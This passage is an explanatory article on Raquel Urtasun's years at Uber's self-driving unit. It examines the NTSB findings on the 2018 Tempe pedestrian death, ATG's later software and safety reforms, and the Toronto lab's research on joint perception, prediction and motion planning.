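# Raquel Urtasun at Uber's self-driving unit, 2017 to 2021, and what her tenure shows about safety

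## What was Uber ATG, and what was Urtasun's job there?

Raquel Urtasun is a Spanish-born computer scientist at the University of Toronto. She works on machine perception, the part of artificial intelligence that helps computers recognise what is around them. In May 2017 she joined the ride-hailing company Uber to open a Toronto research lab for its self-driving unit, the Advanced Technologies Group (ATG), and she later became the unit's chief scientist. She left in 2021, after Uber agreed to sell ATG to a competitor, Aurora, and then founded her own self-driving company, Waabi.

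Ten months after Urtasun arrived, an ATG test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, and federal investigators attributed the death partly to the unit's poor safety culture. Judging her tenure therefore depends on how much of ATG she ran, and there is less evidence about that than her titles suggest.

### Uber's self-driving unit

Uber founded ATG in 2015, with headquarters in Pittsburgh. Company officials told the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents in the United States, that the unit had started with 40 people. By March 2018 it employed more than 1,000 in five locations, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

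The NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*, a background document from the same investigation, describes what each site did. Pittsburgh and San Francisco did the main engineering work on the self-driving system. Toronto did research and development, Detroit worked on improvements to the vehicles, and Tempe tested the cars on public roads. Tempe had 40 test cars and 254 vehicle operators to ride in them, roughly a quarter of ATG's staff. Business Insider interviewed seven current and former employees in 2018. Some sources said ATG spent $600 million a year, and others said the figure was closer to $1 billion.

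Uber had a commercial reason to fund ATG. McBride (2019), in *How to Build a Driverless Car*, a magazine profile of the Toronto lab, reported that Uber was betting on 70 per cent more revenue from ride-hailing once it no longer needed human drivers. The company had lost US$865 million in the last quarter of 2018. In public, Uber's executives preferred to talk about safer roads, a cleaner environment and more livable cities. Urtasun argued in Government Technology's *Uber Drives Toward Autonomous Future, Despite Controversy*, an interview from the start of her time at Uber, that shared rides would become cheaper and more convenient than owning a car. She also expected Uber to keep using human drivers alongside self-driving cars for a long time.

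### How an ATG car drove itself

In early 2018, ATG was testing Volvo XC90 sport utility vehicles fitted with its own automated driving system, which consisted of sensors, computers and software. The system did all the driving, including lane changes, turns and stops at traffic lights, but only on routes that ATG had prepared. Other self-driving companies of the period built their cars in broadly similar ways.

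A lidar unit on the car's roof measured distances in every direction by timing reflected laser light, with a range of more than 100 metres. Eight radars did the same with radio waves, and their long-range beams reached 180 metres. Eleven cameras gave a 360-degree view, and the forward camera also detected road signs and the colour of traffic lights.

The car also needed a high-definition map, which is far more detailed than the map in a phone. ATG employees made each map by driving the route by hand while the sensors recorded it. The map included road markings, curbs, signals, signs, slopes, and fixed objects such as buildings. On later trips, the software compared the incoming sensor data with the map to work out exactly where the car was. It used satellite positioning only at the start, when the operator switched the system on. The operator could switch the system on only on a mapped route.

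Once the car's position was known, the software had to deal with everything that was not on the map. The first step was perception, in which the software combined lidar, radar and camera data to detect objects, track them, calculate their speed and heading, and classify each one as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other".

The software then predicted where each object would go. It generated several possible paths from the object's previous positions and its likely goal, which depended on its class. For example, it usually assigned a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane. Prediction therefore depended on accurate perception, because an object in the wrong class could also get the wrong goal.

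The last step was motion planning, in which the software chose the car's path and speed. It started with the mapped route as its plan. If an object's predicted path crossed the car's, the software changed the plan, normally with gentle adjustments to steering and speed.

ATG's vehicle operators, whom most people call safety drivers, had to watch both the road and the system, keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake, and take control in an emergency. They also had to report unusual events on a tablet. Two people shared these duties in each car until the autumn of 2017, when ATG gave them all to one. Early in her time at Uber, Urtasun told *Toronto Life* that the technology was "not yet good enough" to do without a human. She said in the same interview that her own work was on how the car "perceives and predicts", which are the first two software steps.

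### The Toronto lab

Travis Kalanick, then Uber's chief executive, announced Urtasun's hire on 8 May 2017. In *Transforming transportation in Toronto* (Kalanick, 2017), he wrote that she would lead a new branch of ATG, the first outside the United States, and that her team would strengthen the engineering work in San Francisco and Pittsburgh.

ATG was in trouble when Urtasun joined. Waymo, the self-driving company that grew out of Google, was suing Uber over stolen trade secrets, and ATG's leader, Anthony Levandowski, had just lost his post because of the dispute. Axios' *Uber expands self driving car efforts with Toronto team* (2017) noted that several engineers and managers had left in the previous year.

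Urtasun was Uber's first and only choice to run the lab, according to McBride, and Uber accepted her conditions that the lab stay in Toronto and that she and her staff could publish their research freely. McBride found the second condition baffling in such a competitive business. Urtasun answered that no algorithm her lab was then developing could fully solve self-driving, that researchers would solve it only by sharing what they knew, and that open publication attracted better people. She did not think Uber would lose its lead, because by the time rivals had read a paper, her lab would have moved on to the next generation.

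The Associated Press' *Uber setting up artificial intelligence lab in Toronto* (2017) reported that Urtasun would also remain a professor for one day a week and bring eight students with her to Uber, but she told Government Technology that the eight were a mix of students and postdocs. She said in U of T News' *Love of Canada keeps U of T self-driving car expert in Toronto* (2017) that they would continue their studies while at Uber. In 2019 McBride still found some of Urtasun's doctoral students working full time at the lab while they finished their theses.

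Uber also sponsored the Vector Institute, a new centre for artificial intelligence research in Toronto that Urtasun had helped to found. *Professor Raquel Urtasun*, a notice from Osler, the law firm that represented her in the deal, puts the commitment at $5 million over several years.

The lab stayed small by ATG's standards. The Logic's *Uber's self-driving car research team has issues navigating with large vehicles*, an article from early 2019, reported that the lab had just over 50 people and planned to reach 100 by the end of that year. McBride counted 60 in May 2019. Sixty people would be about one in twenty of ATG's staff, if the unit was still about its 2018 size.

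The job of Urtasun's lab is usually described as building the car's "brain," a word she used for two rather different things. In the University of Toronto's announcement of her move, the brain is perception, the software that turns sensor data into an explanation of the scene. That fits the lab's first assignments, which Axios listed as perception, localization (working out where the car is) and mapping, and general machine learning. By 2019 the ambition had grown. McBride described the lab as the only one at Uber devoted expressly to the fleet's brain, and Urtasun told him about a single AI system that would learn the whole task of driving and replace the chain of separate steps.

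Neither the NTSB's account nor McBride's profile shows how much of the Toronto lab's code, if any, was running in ATG's test cars in March 2018. The NTSB placed core development in Pittsburgh and San Francisco, and it described the kind of step-by-step system that Urtasun wanted to replace. McBride's profile describes the single system she wanted instead as still to come.

### When did she become chief scientist?

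Urtasun, in *Raquel Urtasun Home Page*, lists herself as Chief Scientist and Head of R&D at Uber ATG for the whole period from 2017 to 2021. Read literally, this makes her the senior scientist of the entire unit on the night of the Tempe crash.

The documents from 2017 point to a smaller job. In his announcement, Kalanick described her as leading the Toronto branch and did not mention a chief scientist's post. The news list on her website lists her as joining on 1 May 2017 as "Head of Uber ATG Toronto". She used only that title in her biographies for two talks at different workshops that December, *Machine Learning for Self-Driving Cars* and *Deep Learning for Self-Driving Cars*.

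Speakers' biographies are weak evidence because people reuse them for years. Both of these still list a Canada Research Chair, a government-funded professorship that Urtasun said she resigned to join Uber. But somebody had updated the text to include the Toronto job, and it would have been odd to add that and leave out a more senior title.

The earliest citable use of "chief scientist" with a firm date is from 9 April 2019, in a photo caption in Business Insider India's *Uber's chief self-driving scientist reveals how different the world will look* (2019). The article in The Logic also uses the title and could be weeks or months older. It has no clear date, but it describes Uber's stock market listing as still to come later in 2019. Urtasun's *RI Seminar*, the notice for a talk at Carnegie Mellon University, gives both titles and the month of October but no year. It mentions awards from 2018,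 so it cannot be earlier than October 2018.

Uber does not seem to have announced the appointment publicly. The new title came into public use between December 2017 and April 2019, a period that includes the March 2018 crash. The evidence is weak, but the most likely explanation is that she was head of the Toronto site at the time of the crash and that her website later combined two jobs into one line. Uber may instead have appointed her earlier without publicising it.

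Urtasun kept her first title when she received the second. In October 2019 the University of Toronto described her as both chief scientist of ATG and head of its Toronto lab. Her role as chief scientist covered only ATG. Uber had a chief scientist for the whole company, the machine-learning researcher Zoubin Ghahramani, whose appointment Fortune (2017) reported in March 2017. Some later pages are less precise about these roles. Full Stack Deep Learning's *Raquel Urtasun (Uber ATG)* (2019), a guest lecture page, calls her "Chief Scientist and Head of Uber ATG", which almost certainly just omits the word "Toronto".

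### Who ran what

Eric Meyhofer, a hardware engineer, led ATG after taking over from Levandowski in the spring of 2017. According to Business Insider, Jon Thomason, a vice president of software under Meyhofer, ran the regular meetings where managers decided which software faults to fix first.

Road testing had its own managers. The NTSB found that in Tempe, a site manager and 16 supervisors, called flight managers, oversaw the vehicle operators. ATG had a technical team for system safety, but no separate division for operational safety and no full-time safety manager. The head of operations also did that job. Business Insider's *Uber employees describe a stressful and 'ridiculous' culture* names another manager, Rob Shoup, as responsible for safety in an episode involving test drivers in Pittsburgh in December 2017.

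Urtasun appears in neither the NTSB's description of ATG's operations nor Business Insider's long investigation of the months before the crash, which doesn't mention Toronto either. This is some evidence that she wasn't involved in testing, since the reporters had internal emails and meeting notes as well as interviews. But the evidence is limited, because they were writing about a feud between Pittsburgh and San Francisco, and her lab was less than a year old when the crash happened.

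Her authority inside the lab is much better documented. She hired its researchers and set its direction. By 2019, Inmar Givoni, who ran the engineering team, and Olga Palatnik, who managed the technology program, were senior managers under her. Uber also had a few cars in the lab's city by then. McBride reported that a two-person crew drove each car manually, only to collect data, but he did not say whether the crews reported to Urtasun.

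Neither Kalanick's announcement nor McBride's profile names Urtasun's superior. Meyhofer is the most likely candidate, but that is a guess. It is also unclear from these sources whether she sat on Meyhofer's senior leadership team, whether she had any say over which software went into the test cars, and whether becoming chief scientist changed either of those things. Thomson Reuters reported that she told an audience in April 2019 that it was her job to make sure accidents did not happen. She could have meant only that her algorithms had to work, so the remark is poor evidence that she could have ordered a car off the road.

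## What failed in the Tempe crash, and what did ATG change?

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an ATG test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe. The car was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test loop and had been driving itself for 19 minutes. ATG's cars had covered that route about 50,000 times. The road was dry and had working streetlights.

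The sensors worked. According to the NTSB, the car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet (107 metres) away, and the system tracked her from then on. But the software never correctly predicted her path, and by the time it detected an emergency, ATG's rules kept it from braking hard.

### The last 5.6 seconds

Herzberg was walking from the car's left to its right. The table follows the NTSB's reconstruction from the car's data. "Other" was ATG's label for an unknown object.

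| Seconds before impact | Car's speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
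| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

None of these predicted paths crossed the road. One reason is that the software discarded an object's earlier positions whenever the label changed. Each time Herzberg's label changed from "vehicle" to "other" or "bicycle", the software treated her as an object that had just appeared, with no direction of travel. When a label lasted long enough for the software to record some positions, it assumed she would continue along her lane, as it usually did for vehicles and bicycles.

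Even if ATG's software had correctly classified the victim as a pedestrian, it might not have predicted that the victim would cross the road. The software never assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing a road away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing only from a person's measured movement, and only while it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. ATG knew that people jaywalk. Its training course prepared operators for jaywalkers, and operators told investigators that they routinely met them on test drives.

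The discarded history looks like the more basic of the two faults. Perception software often mislabels things, and a person beside a bicycle is hard to classify when bags or the frame are in the way. But a record of Herzberg's positions would have shown something moving steadily towards the car's lane, however the software labelled it.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the pedestrian was partly in the car's lane. The software planned to steer around her to the right, the direction she was walking. At 1.2 seconds, steering around her was no longer possible, and the software detected an emergency for the first time.

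The software then did nothing for one second. ATG called this pause "action suppression" and used it whenever avoiding a collision required harder or more sudden braking than ATG normally allowed. ATG worried that a car would brake violently for a hazard that did not exist. The pause gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the car did not alert the operator when the pause began.

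A second rule applied when the pause ended. The software could brake up to its limit if that would still prevent the collision. If it wouldn't, the software was designed to sound an alarm and slow the car gently, even though harder braking would have reduced the force of the impact. The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, and the operator took hold of the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. It had slowed by then mostly for a right turn planned at the next intersection.

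### Would immediate braking have helped?

A rough calculation suggests that the braking limits mattered at least as much in the death as the one-second pause, the most startling part of the design. The NTSB supplied the inputs below but did not make the estimate.

When the software recognised the emergency, the car was travelling at 43.2 mph, or 19.3 metres per second. Its recorded speeds imply that it was about 22.3 metres from the point of impact. It covered about 18.7 metres of that in the next second and just over 3.5 metres in the last fifth of a second.

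ATG limited the car's deceleration to 7 m/s² and its jerk, the rate at which deceleration builds up, to 5 m/s³. At that rate, the brakes needed 7 ÷ 5 = 1.4 seconds to reach the maximum deceleration.

Suppose the car had started braking at once within those limits. After t seconds it would have lost ½ × 5 × t² of its speed and travelled 19.3t − (5t³ ÷ 6) metres. It would have covered 22.3 metres in about 1.23 seconds, before the brakes reached full permitted force. Its speed would then have been 19.3 − 2.5 × 1.23² = 15.5 m/s, or about 35 mph.

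After the crash, ATG raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³. At that limit, braking reaches 7 m/s² in 0.35 seconds, while the car travels 6.6 metres and slows to 18.1 m/s. Braking at 7 m/s² over the remaining 15.7 metres cuts the impact speed to √(18.1² − 2 × 7 × 15.7), or about 10.4 m/s (23 mph).

Removing the pause while keeping the old jerk limit would have cut the impact speed by only about 4 mph. Raising the jerk limit while keeping the pause would have cut it even less, because 0.2 seconds of braking slows the car by about 1 mph. ATG had to change both and also let the car brake when it could no longer avoid a collision.

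The estimate assumes brakes that respond perfectly and ignores that the car was already slowing for the turn. It also ignores the little further Herzberg would have walked, since the higher jerk limit would have delayed the car by about a quarter of a second. The car could brake harder than ATG allowed. Tempe police determined that it could brake at an average of 0.92 g, about 9 m/s². If it had braked at that rate from the first instant, which no real brake can do, it would have stopped in about 21 metres, just short of her.

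If the system had predicted the collision 3.9 seconds before impact, when the car was 243 feet (74 metres) away, steady braking of less than 3 m/s² would have stopped it in time. The failure to predict the pedestrian's path therefore did more harm than any of the braking rules.

### The missing backups

The NTSB expected a system under development to make mistakes. It mainly criticized ATG for removing several of the safeguards that could have caught them.

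A standard Volvo XC90 has emergency braking that detects pedestrians, but ATG disabled this feature whenever its own system was driving. Volvo's radars and ATG's used the same frequencies, and the brakes weren't designed to prioritise one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk with its emergency braking on. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Braking would have begun 1.4 seconds before impact, only 0.2 seconds before ATG's software recognised the emergency.

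Volvo had an interest in that answer, and its simulation assumed ideal sensors. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation, tested a real XC90 on a closed course with a moving dummy and a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

With Volvo's system off, ATG depended on the operator. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down towards it for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads, including 23 glances in roughly the last three minutes. The final glance began about six seconds before impact and lasted five. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and react, according to the NTSB, and would probably have avoided her or at least hit her more slowly.

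The operator had broken a clear rule, but her inattention was also predictable. People become worse at supervising a machine the less often it fails, a problem known as automation complacency. This operator had been around the same loop 73 times with the system driving. ATG's switch to one operator per car in autumn 2017 had removed a colleague who could also watch the road and might have objected to the phone. ATG told investigators that a new tablet had made it simple enough for one person to record unusual events, and that using one operator per car let it run more cars. The remaining operator had to look away from the road to use the tablet.

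ATG could have discovered the phone use, because every car had a camera facing the operator. Supervisors rarely watched the recordings, usually only after someone had reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, ATG caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy, fired nine and retrained the other nine. Managers should have realized from this that the problem was common. Investigators found no sign that anyone at ATG had ever reviewed video of the operator in the Tempe crash.

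IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* added that Uber could not produce records of when it had made phone checks. The article overstated the case in reporting that Uber admitted it had never tested for drugs. According to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Factual Report*, ATG tested some new employees, but only those who started in or before May 2017. The Tempe operator started in June and never took a test, even after the crash. The NTSB found no evidence that drugs or fatigue affected her driving, but it treated the missed testing as a sign that ATG enforced its own rules loosely.

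ATG had no operational safety division and no formal safety plan. The head of operations covered safety but had no experience in safety management. For general guidance, ATG relied on Uber's company-wide values, which included "We do the right thing. Period." and "We make bold bets."

The fleet's crash record would not have caused alarm. ATG's cars had 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves between September 2016 and March 2018. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test car. The test car struck something in only two, a bent post and a parked car, and the operator had already taken over before it hit the parked car. Such a record contains little information about rare, severe failures.

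### Cause and responsibility

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It said ATG contributed by assessing safety risks poorly, overseeing operators ineffectively, and doing too little to counter automation complacency, and it attributed all three failures to ATG's "inadequate safety culture". The other contributing factors were that Herzberg crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired and that the Arizona Department of Transportation did not oversee testing sufficiently.

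Tests found methamphetamine in Herzberg's blood, at a level that strongly indicated impairment. The NTSB thought this might explain why she crossed in front of an approaching car, but could not tell whether she had failed to see the car or had expected it to slow down. The place was also confusing, because a decorative brick pattern on the central median looked like a footpath, even though signs prohibited crossing there. The nearest crosswalk was 380 feet away. The city replaced the bricks with rocks after the crash.

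Arizona did not require companies to apply for permission to test a self-driving car with a person inside, and still didn't when the NTSB finished its investigation in November 2019. California required a permit.

The NTSB investigates to prevent further accidents and does not assign fault or legal liability, so its finding of "probable cause" does not mean the operator was more to blame than ATG. Its vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, added a statement calling the crash "predictable and avoidable". He saw automation complacency in ATG's managers as well as in the operator, because the managers had removed the second person from the car when testing seemed to be going well. That seems right, since the operator's distraction explains why nobody braked that night but not why the car had no other protection.

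Streetsblog's *Report Uber's Software Flaws Led to Fatal Crash* (2019) noted that prosecutors had not charged Uber or its officials and that the company had quickly settled with Herzberg's family.

The NTSB made six recommendations, only one of them to ATG. It asked ATG to finish building a safety management system, a formal, organisation-wide way to set safety policy, manage risks, check that the controls work and train staff. In two others, it asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator, to require developers to submit safety self-assessments and to evaluate them. Submission was voluntary, and only 16 developers had submitted one, although California alone had approved 62 testing permits. The NTSB also asked Arizona to require applications and have experts review them, and asked an association of state motor vehicle officials to encourage other states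 to do the same.

### What ATG changed

ATG stopped all testing on public roads the day after the crash. Arizona suspended ATG's permission to test a week later, and ATG closed the Tempe site in May. It then reviewed its own practices and hired outside consultants to examine its safety culture.

Testing resumed on 20 December 2018 on a one-mile loop near ATG's Pittsburgh headquarters, at no more than 25 mph. Eleven months later ATG was still choosing to limit itself to that loop. Each car again carried two people, whom ATG now called mission specialists. They had at least 30 hours of training and assessment before driving a test car, and could spend no more than four hours per shift in the driver's seat. A new camera sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor if the person at the wheel looked away from the road for several seconds.

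The software changes dealt directly with the failures in Tempe. ATG stopped discarding an object's history when its label changed, and it added jaywalking to the goals the software could assign to a pedestrian. It also removed action suppression, raised the jerk limit and allowed emergency braking even when a collision was unavoidable. ATG had switched off Volvo's emergency braking because of a technical conflict with its own system, which the two companies solved only after someone had died. ATG moved its radars to a different frequency and worked with Volvo on which system's braking commands should take priority, so Volvo's emergency braking could stay on.

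ATG also set up a separate safety department under an experienced safety manager. It moved operational safety and training there, away from the teams that developed and tested the cars. Any employee could now report a concern and ask for testing to stop.

These reforms were substantial, and the NTSB thought the organisational ones might bring the most lasting benefit. In its formal findings it was more cautious, writing that the combination of ATG's plans and its new oversight of operators "begins to address" the problems. In May 2019, ATG's head of operational safety told investigators that the safety management system could take four or five years to implement. The NTSB had seen documents confirming that ATG now tested for drugs, but its evidence for the safety management system was mostly a presentation and a plan.

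In *Highly Automated Vehicles*, his testimony to the US Senate as NTSB chairman, Sumwalt (2019) acknowledged ATG's improvements and said the board remained concerned about safety culture at the many other companies doing similar tests. In August 2020, Uber promised to publish more safety information about its self-driving cars (Laing, 2020, *Uber Expands Self-Driving Safety Report After NTSB Slams Culture*). More disclosure helps outsiders check a company's claims, but it doesn't show that the cars had become safer.

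### ATG's rerun of the crash

The NTSB asked ATG whether its changes would have made a difference in Tempe. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, ATG ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of its software. ATG reported that the new version would have recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact, at 88 metres, and predicted that she was crossing the road. The car would have started braking more than four seconds before impact and avoided her.

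The result is believable, since a car that starts braking that early has plenty of room to stop. But it is weak evidence that the new software was safe, because ATG's engineers had spent months studying what went wrong in this case and had changed the rules responsible. It would have been alarming if the software had still failed the test.

A single replay also doesn't measure false alarms, which were the reason for action suppression. Software that braked for every object near the road would also have saved Herzberg, but it would have been useless in traffic. ATG told the NTSB that false alarms had not increased since it removed action suppression, but by then its cars had been driving at no more than 25 mph. On a 45 mph road, the software would have to detect and assess hazards from much further away.

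The September version also included other changes, so the rerun could not show which change had made the difference. ATG also ran the test itself, though it had a stake in the result. Volvo had a similar conflict of interest, but its simulation varied how the pedestrian moved. A convincing test would have used many situations that the engineers had not seen, with people in different positions, partly hidden or carrying awkward objects. It would also have counted unnecessary braking as well as collisions.

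### The Toronto lab's part

The software that failed in Tempe handled perception and prediction, the two subjects Urtasun had said she worked on. This raises the question of whether her lab, ten months old at the time of the crash, had written any of it.

The NTSB's main report mentions Toronto only as the site of an ATG office and one of the places where ATG tested its cars. Neither that report, the operations report, nor the report on the car's automation mentions Urtasun or her lab. All three describe what the software did but don't identify the teams that wrote or approved it.

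Noah Zych, who represented ATG in the investigation, is the only ATG employee named in the NTSB's three documents, so the absence of other names is little evidence that the lab was uninvolved. The lab's work on prediction doesn't show that its code was in the car either, since a research group can work on prediction for years before any of its methods reach a vehicle. ATG's records of who wrote and approved the March 2018 software could show whether the lab contributed to it, but the three documents don't include those records.

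## What did the Toronto lab research, and did it address failures like those in Tempe?

Urtasun thought most companies were building self-driving software the wrong way. They split the work into detection, tracking, prediction and motion planning, and she told McBride in 2019 that each part took hundreds of people to engineer, which was slowing the field down. She wanted a single system that would avoid this. She also expected to save money on maps, because her lab's software could build one from fewer passes along each street. Industry estimates put the cost of mapping the United States once at $2 billion.

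Those are arguments about speed and cost. In their papers, her researchers also argued that if each step passes only its conclusions to the next, later steps can't correct an early mistake. That safety argument fits the Tempe crash fairly well, and some of the lab's methods bear directly on what went wrong there. But the researchers tested these methods on recorded drives and in simulators, and neither their papers nor McBride's profile shows that any of them controlled an ATG car on a public road.

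The lab published many papers. Urtasun lists 30 accepted at conferences in 2020 alone, though some may have come from her university group. ATG researchers wrote or co-wrote the eight discussed here.

### Training the steps together

In *Fast and Furious* (2018), Luo, Yang and Urtasun warned that a chain of separately trained steps could cause "catastrophic failures", because later steps cannot recover from errors made at the start. They presented the paper in June 2018, three months after the Tempe crash, but had probably written the warning before the crash, since conferences take months to review papers.

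Their alternative was one neural network that detected vehicles, tracked them and predicted their movement. It took in the last five lidar scans, corrected for the test car's own motion. When the scans are laid over each other, a parked car's points line up and a moving car's points form a trail, from which the network can estimate speed and direction. The network drew a box around each vehicle and further boxes at its predicted positions in the following scans. If a new detection overlapped with an earlier prediction, the software treated the two as the same vehicle and averaged the boxes, so it could keep following a vehicle briefly hidden behind something else. The whole process took 30 milliseconds.

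Luo and colleagues tested the network on recordings from several North American cities. Its tracking accuracy was 80.9 per cent, compared with 73.1 per cent when they applied a standard matching method to the same detections. All the detectors they compared did poorly at 100 metres, where few laser points come back. Luo said in the University of Toronto's *U of T researchers make advances with new algorithm* that joint training let the tasks correct one another's mistakes.

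In Tempe, ATG's software lost Herzberg's direction of travel because it discarded her earlier positions whenever her label changed. A network that works out motion from the raw scans doesn't depend on the label in that way. But *Fast and Furious* covered only vehicles and left pedestrians for later work. *PnPNet* (Liang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) went further by building a track for each object and using it to predict the object's path. The Tempe software had discarded this kind of record. ATG fixed that fault without either network, by changing a rule in its existing software.

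Researchers were still working on joint detection and prediction years after Uber sold ATG. *ForeSight* (2025) describes a newer system of this kind and cites both *Fast and Furious* and *PnPNet*.

### A planner that learned from human drivers

*Fast and Furious* did not extend to deciding what the car should do. Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2021) added that step in *End-to-end Interpretable Neural Motion Planner*, which they first presented in 2019.

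Their network took in one second of lidar scans and a high-definition map, and it had two outputs. One was a set of boxes around other vehicles, with each vehicle's predicted positions over the next three seconds. The other was a "cost volume", a stack of seven maps of the area around the car, half a second apart. Each map gave every location a cost, which was high if the car should not be there at that moment. To score a possible path s, the software looked up the car's position at each of the seven moments and added the costs:

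C(s) = c₀(s₀) + c₁(s₁) + … + c₆(s₆)

Because checking every drivable path would take too long, the software sampled straight lines, arcs and smooth curves, combined them with different rates of braking or acceleration, and chose the path with the lowest total.

Nobody can write down the correct cost of every location, so Zeng and colleagues trained the network on what human drivers had done. For each recorded drive, they generated alternative paths and compared them with the human's. At each moment, the loss (the error that training tries to reduce) was:

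[ĉ − c + d + γ]₊

ĉ is the cost of the human's position, c is the cost of the alternative position, and d is the distance between them. γ is an extra penalty if the alternative breaks a traffic rule or hits something. The brackets with a plus sign mean that negative values count as zero. Suppose the human's position has a cost of 2, and an alternative 3 metres away has a cost of 6 and a penalty of 5 because it would hit a car. The loss is 2 − 6 + 3 + 5 = 4, and training pushes the two costs apart until they differ by at least 8 (3 + 5). The researchers summed this loss over all seven moments and used only the worst alternative for each drive. They also added a second loss for errors in detecting vehicles and predicting their movement.

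The data came from 6,500 recorded scenarios with about 1.4 million frames, and the researchers kept 1,000 scenarios for the final test. These were the results for plans three seconds long:

| Method | Average distance from the human's path (m) | Plans that hit a vehicle (%) | Plans that crossed a solid yellow line (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the car's past motion | 2.03 | 1.81 | 6.73 |
| Imitate the human directly | 1.92 | 1.72 | 5.38 |
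| Follow the car ahead | 2.80 | 2.39 | 0.64 |
| Same path sampling, hand-written costs | 2.99 | 2.21 | 5.02 |
| Learned cost volume | 2.35 | 0.78 | 2.99 |

The direct imitator stayed closest to the human's path but hit other vehicles more than twice as often as the new planner. Closeness to a human's path is a poor measure of safety, since a small deviation can put the car into the next lane. Without the penalty for breaking rules, the planner's collision rate rose from 0.78 to 1.40 per cent.

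Zeng and colleagues used "interpretable" to mean that engineers could look at the boxes, predictions and cost maps after a mistake and see what had gone wrong. This was an advantage over a network that turns sensor data straight into steering commands. But the boxes and the costs came from separate branches of the network, and Sadat, Casas and colleagues pointed out in *Perceive, Predict, and Plan* (2020) that the two could be inconsistent, so the planner might ignore an object that the other branch had detected. If the car then hit a vehicle, an engineer could find an accurate box around that vehicle and still not know why the car had hit it.

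It would also have been poorly suited to Tempe. It detected only vehicles, and its designers chose the curves it sampled for a city speed limit of 15 metres per second (34 mph), while the car in Tempe was travelling at about 44 mph. Its braking was limited to 5 m/s², less than the 7 m/s² that ATG's software allowed in Tempe. A car using it would still have needed a separate emergency system.

### Objects the software could not identify

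In Tempe, ATG's software treated any object it had labelled "other" as stationary. The lab worked on two parts of this problem: finding objects that belong to no known class, and planning safely when the software is unsure what it has detected.

Wong, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying Unknown Instances for Autonomous Driving*, trained a network to group lidar points that belong to the same object, even if the type of object was unknown. The software first assigned points to known classes such as vehicles, pedestrians and road. It then clustered the remaining points using their positions and the features the network had learned. It found 71 per cent of the unknown objects that people had labelled on ordinary drives, and 67 per cent in a special collection of rare objects, including forklifts, tractors and horses.

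This was better than the methods Wong and colleagues compared it with, but it still missed about a third of the rare objects. They chose not to measure false alarms, because their labels did not cover every object in the scene. That gap is important because ATG had delayed emergency braking for fear of false alarms.

The Tempe software detected Herzberg but failed to predict her path. Wong and colleagues left motion for future work, so their method would have given the car a better outline of an unknown object but not a prediction of where it was going.

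Sadat and colleagues studied a problem closer to the actual failure in Tempe. Most systems give each possible object a confidence score and drop anything below a threshold, so the planner never receives the doubtful objects. Their system replaced the bounding boxes around objects with probability maps. It estimated how likely a vehicle, bicyclist or pedestrian was to occupy each small square of the road, at half-second intervals up to five seconds ahead.

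The planner then added a safety penalty to every path it considered. One part of the penalty grew with the probability that the car would drive through an occupied square. Another part multiplied the probability that something was near the car by the car's speed, so driving fast past an uncertain object raised the penalty. The planner could therefore slow down a little for a possible object before it was sure of an emergency. In Tempe, moderate braking 3.9 seconds before impact would have been enough to avoid the collision.

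The maps would probably also have worked for a person pushing a bicycle, because their classes could overlap. The same square could have a high probability of containing both a pedestrian and a bicycle, and the planner could avoid it without choosing one label. The maps could also represent several possible futures. Sadat and colleagues gave the example of a pedestrian who might either jaywalk or stay on the pavement.

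On recorded drives, 1.78 per cent of the new planner's five-second plans led to a collision, compared with 2.94 per cent for PLT, an earlier ATG planner that used separately trained detection and prediction, and 5.22 per cent for the cost-volume planner. The new planner made only about 1 per cent less progress along its route than PLT, so its lower collision rate did not come from driving much more slowly. The researchers then built 80 difficult scenes in a simulator, in which one or two vehicles came out from behind an obstruction and failed to give way. The full system crashed in 9.8 per cent of runs, compared with 18.5 per cent for a version that used boxes and predicted paths. The only road users that failed to give way in that test were vehicles, so it shows little about how the system would have handled Herzberg, who was a pedestrian.

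None of this research addressed ATG's poor oversight of its operators or the disabling of Volvo's emergency braking. Its relevance to action suppression is less clear. Better prediction would have made suppression matter less, because the car would have braked earlier, but suppression was a rule that ATG had chosen and could have kept even with a better network.

### Testing in simulation

If the software is tested on a recorded drive and brakes where the human driver didn't, the recorded sensor data no longer match what the car would have sensed. Closed-loop simulation solves this by changing the data in response to the car's actions, but only if the simulated data are realistic.

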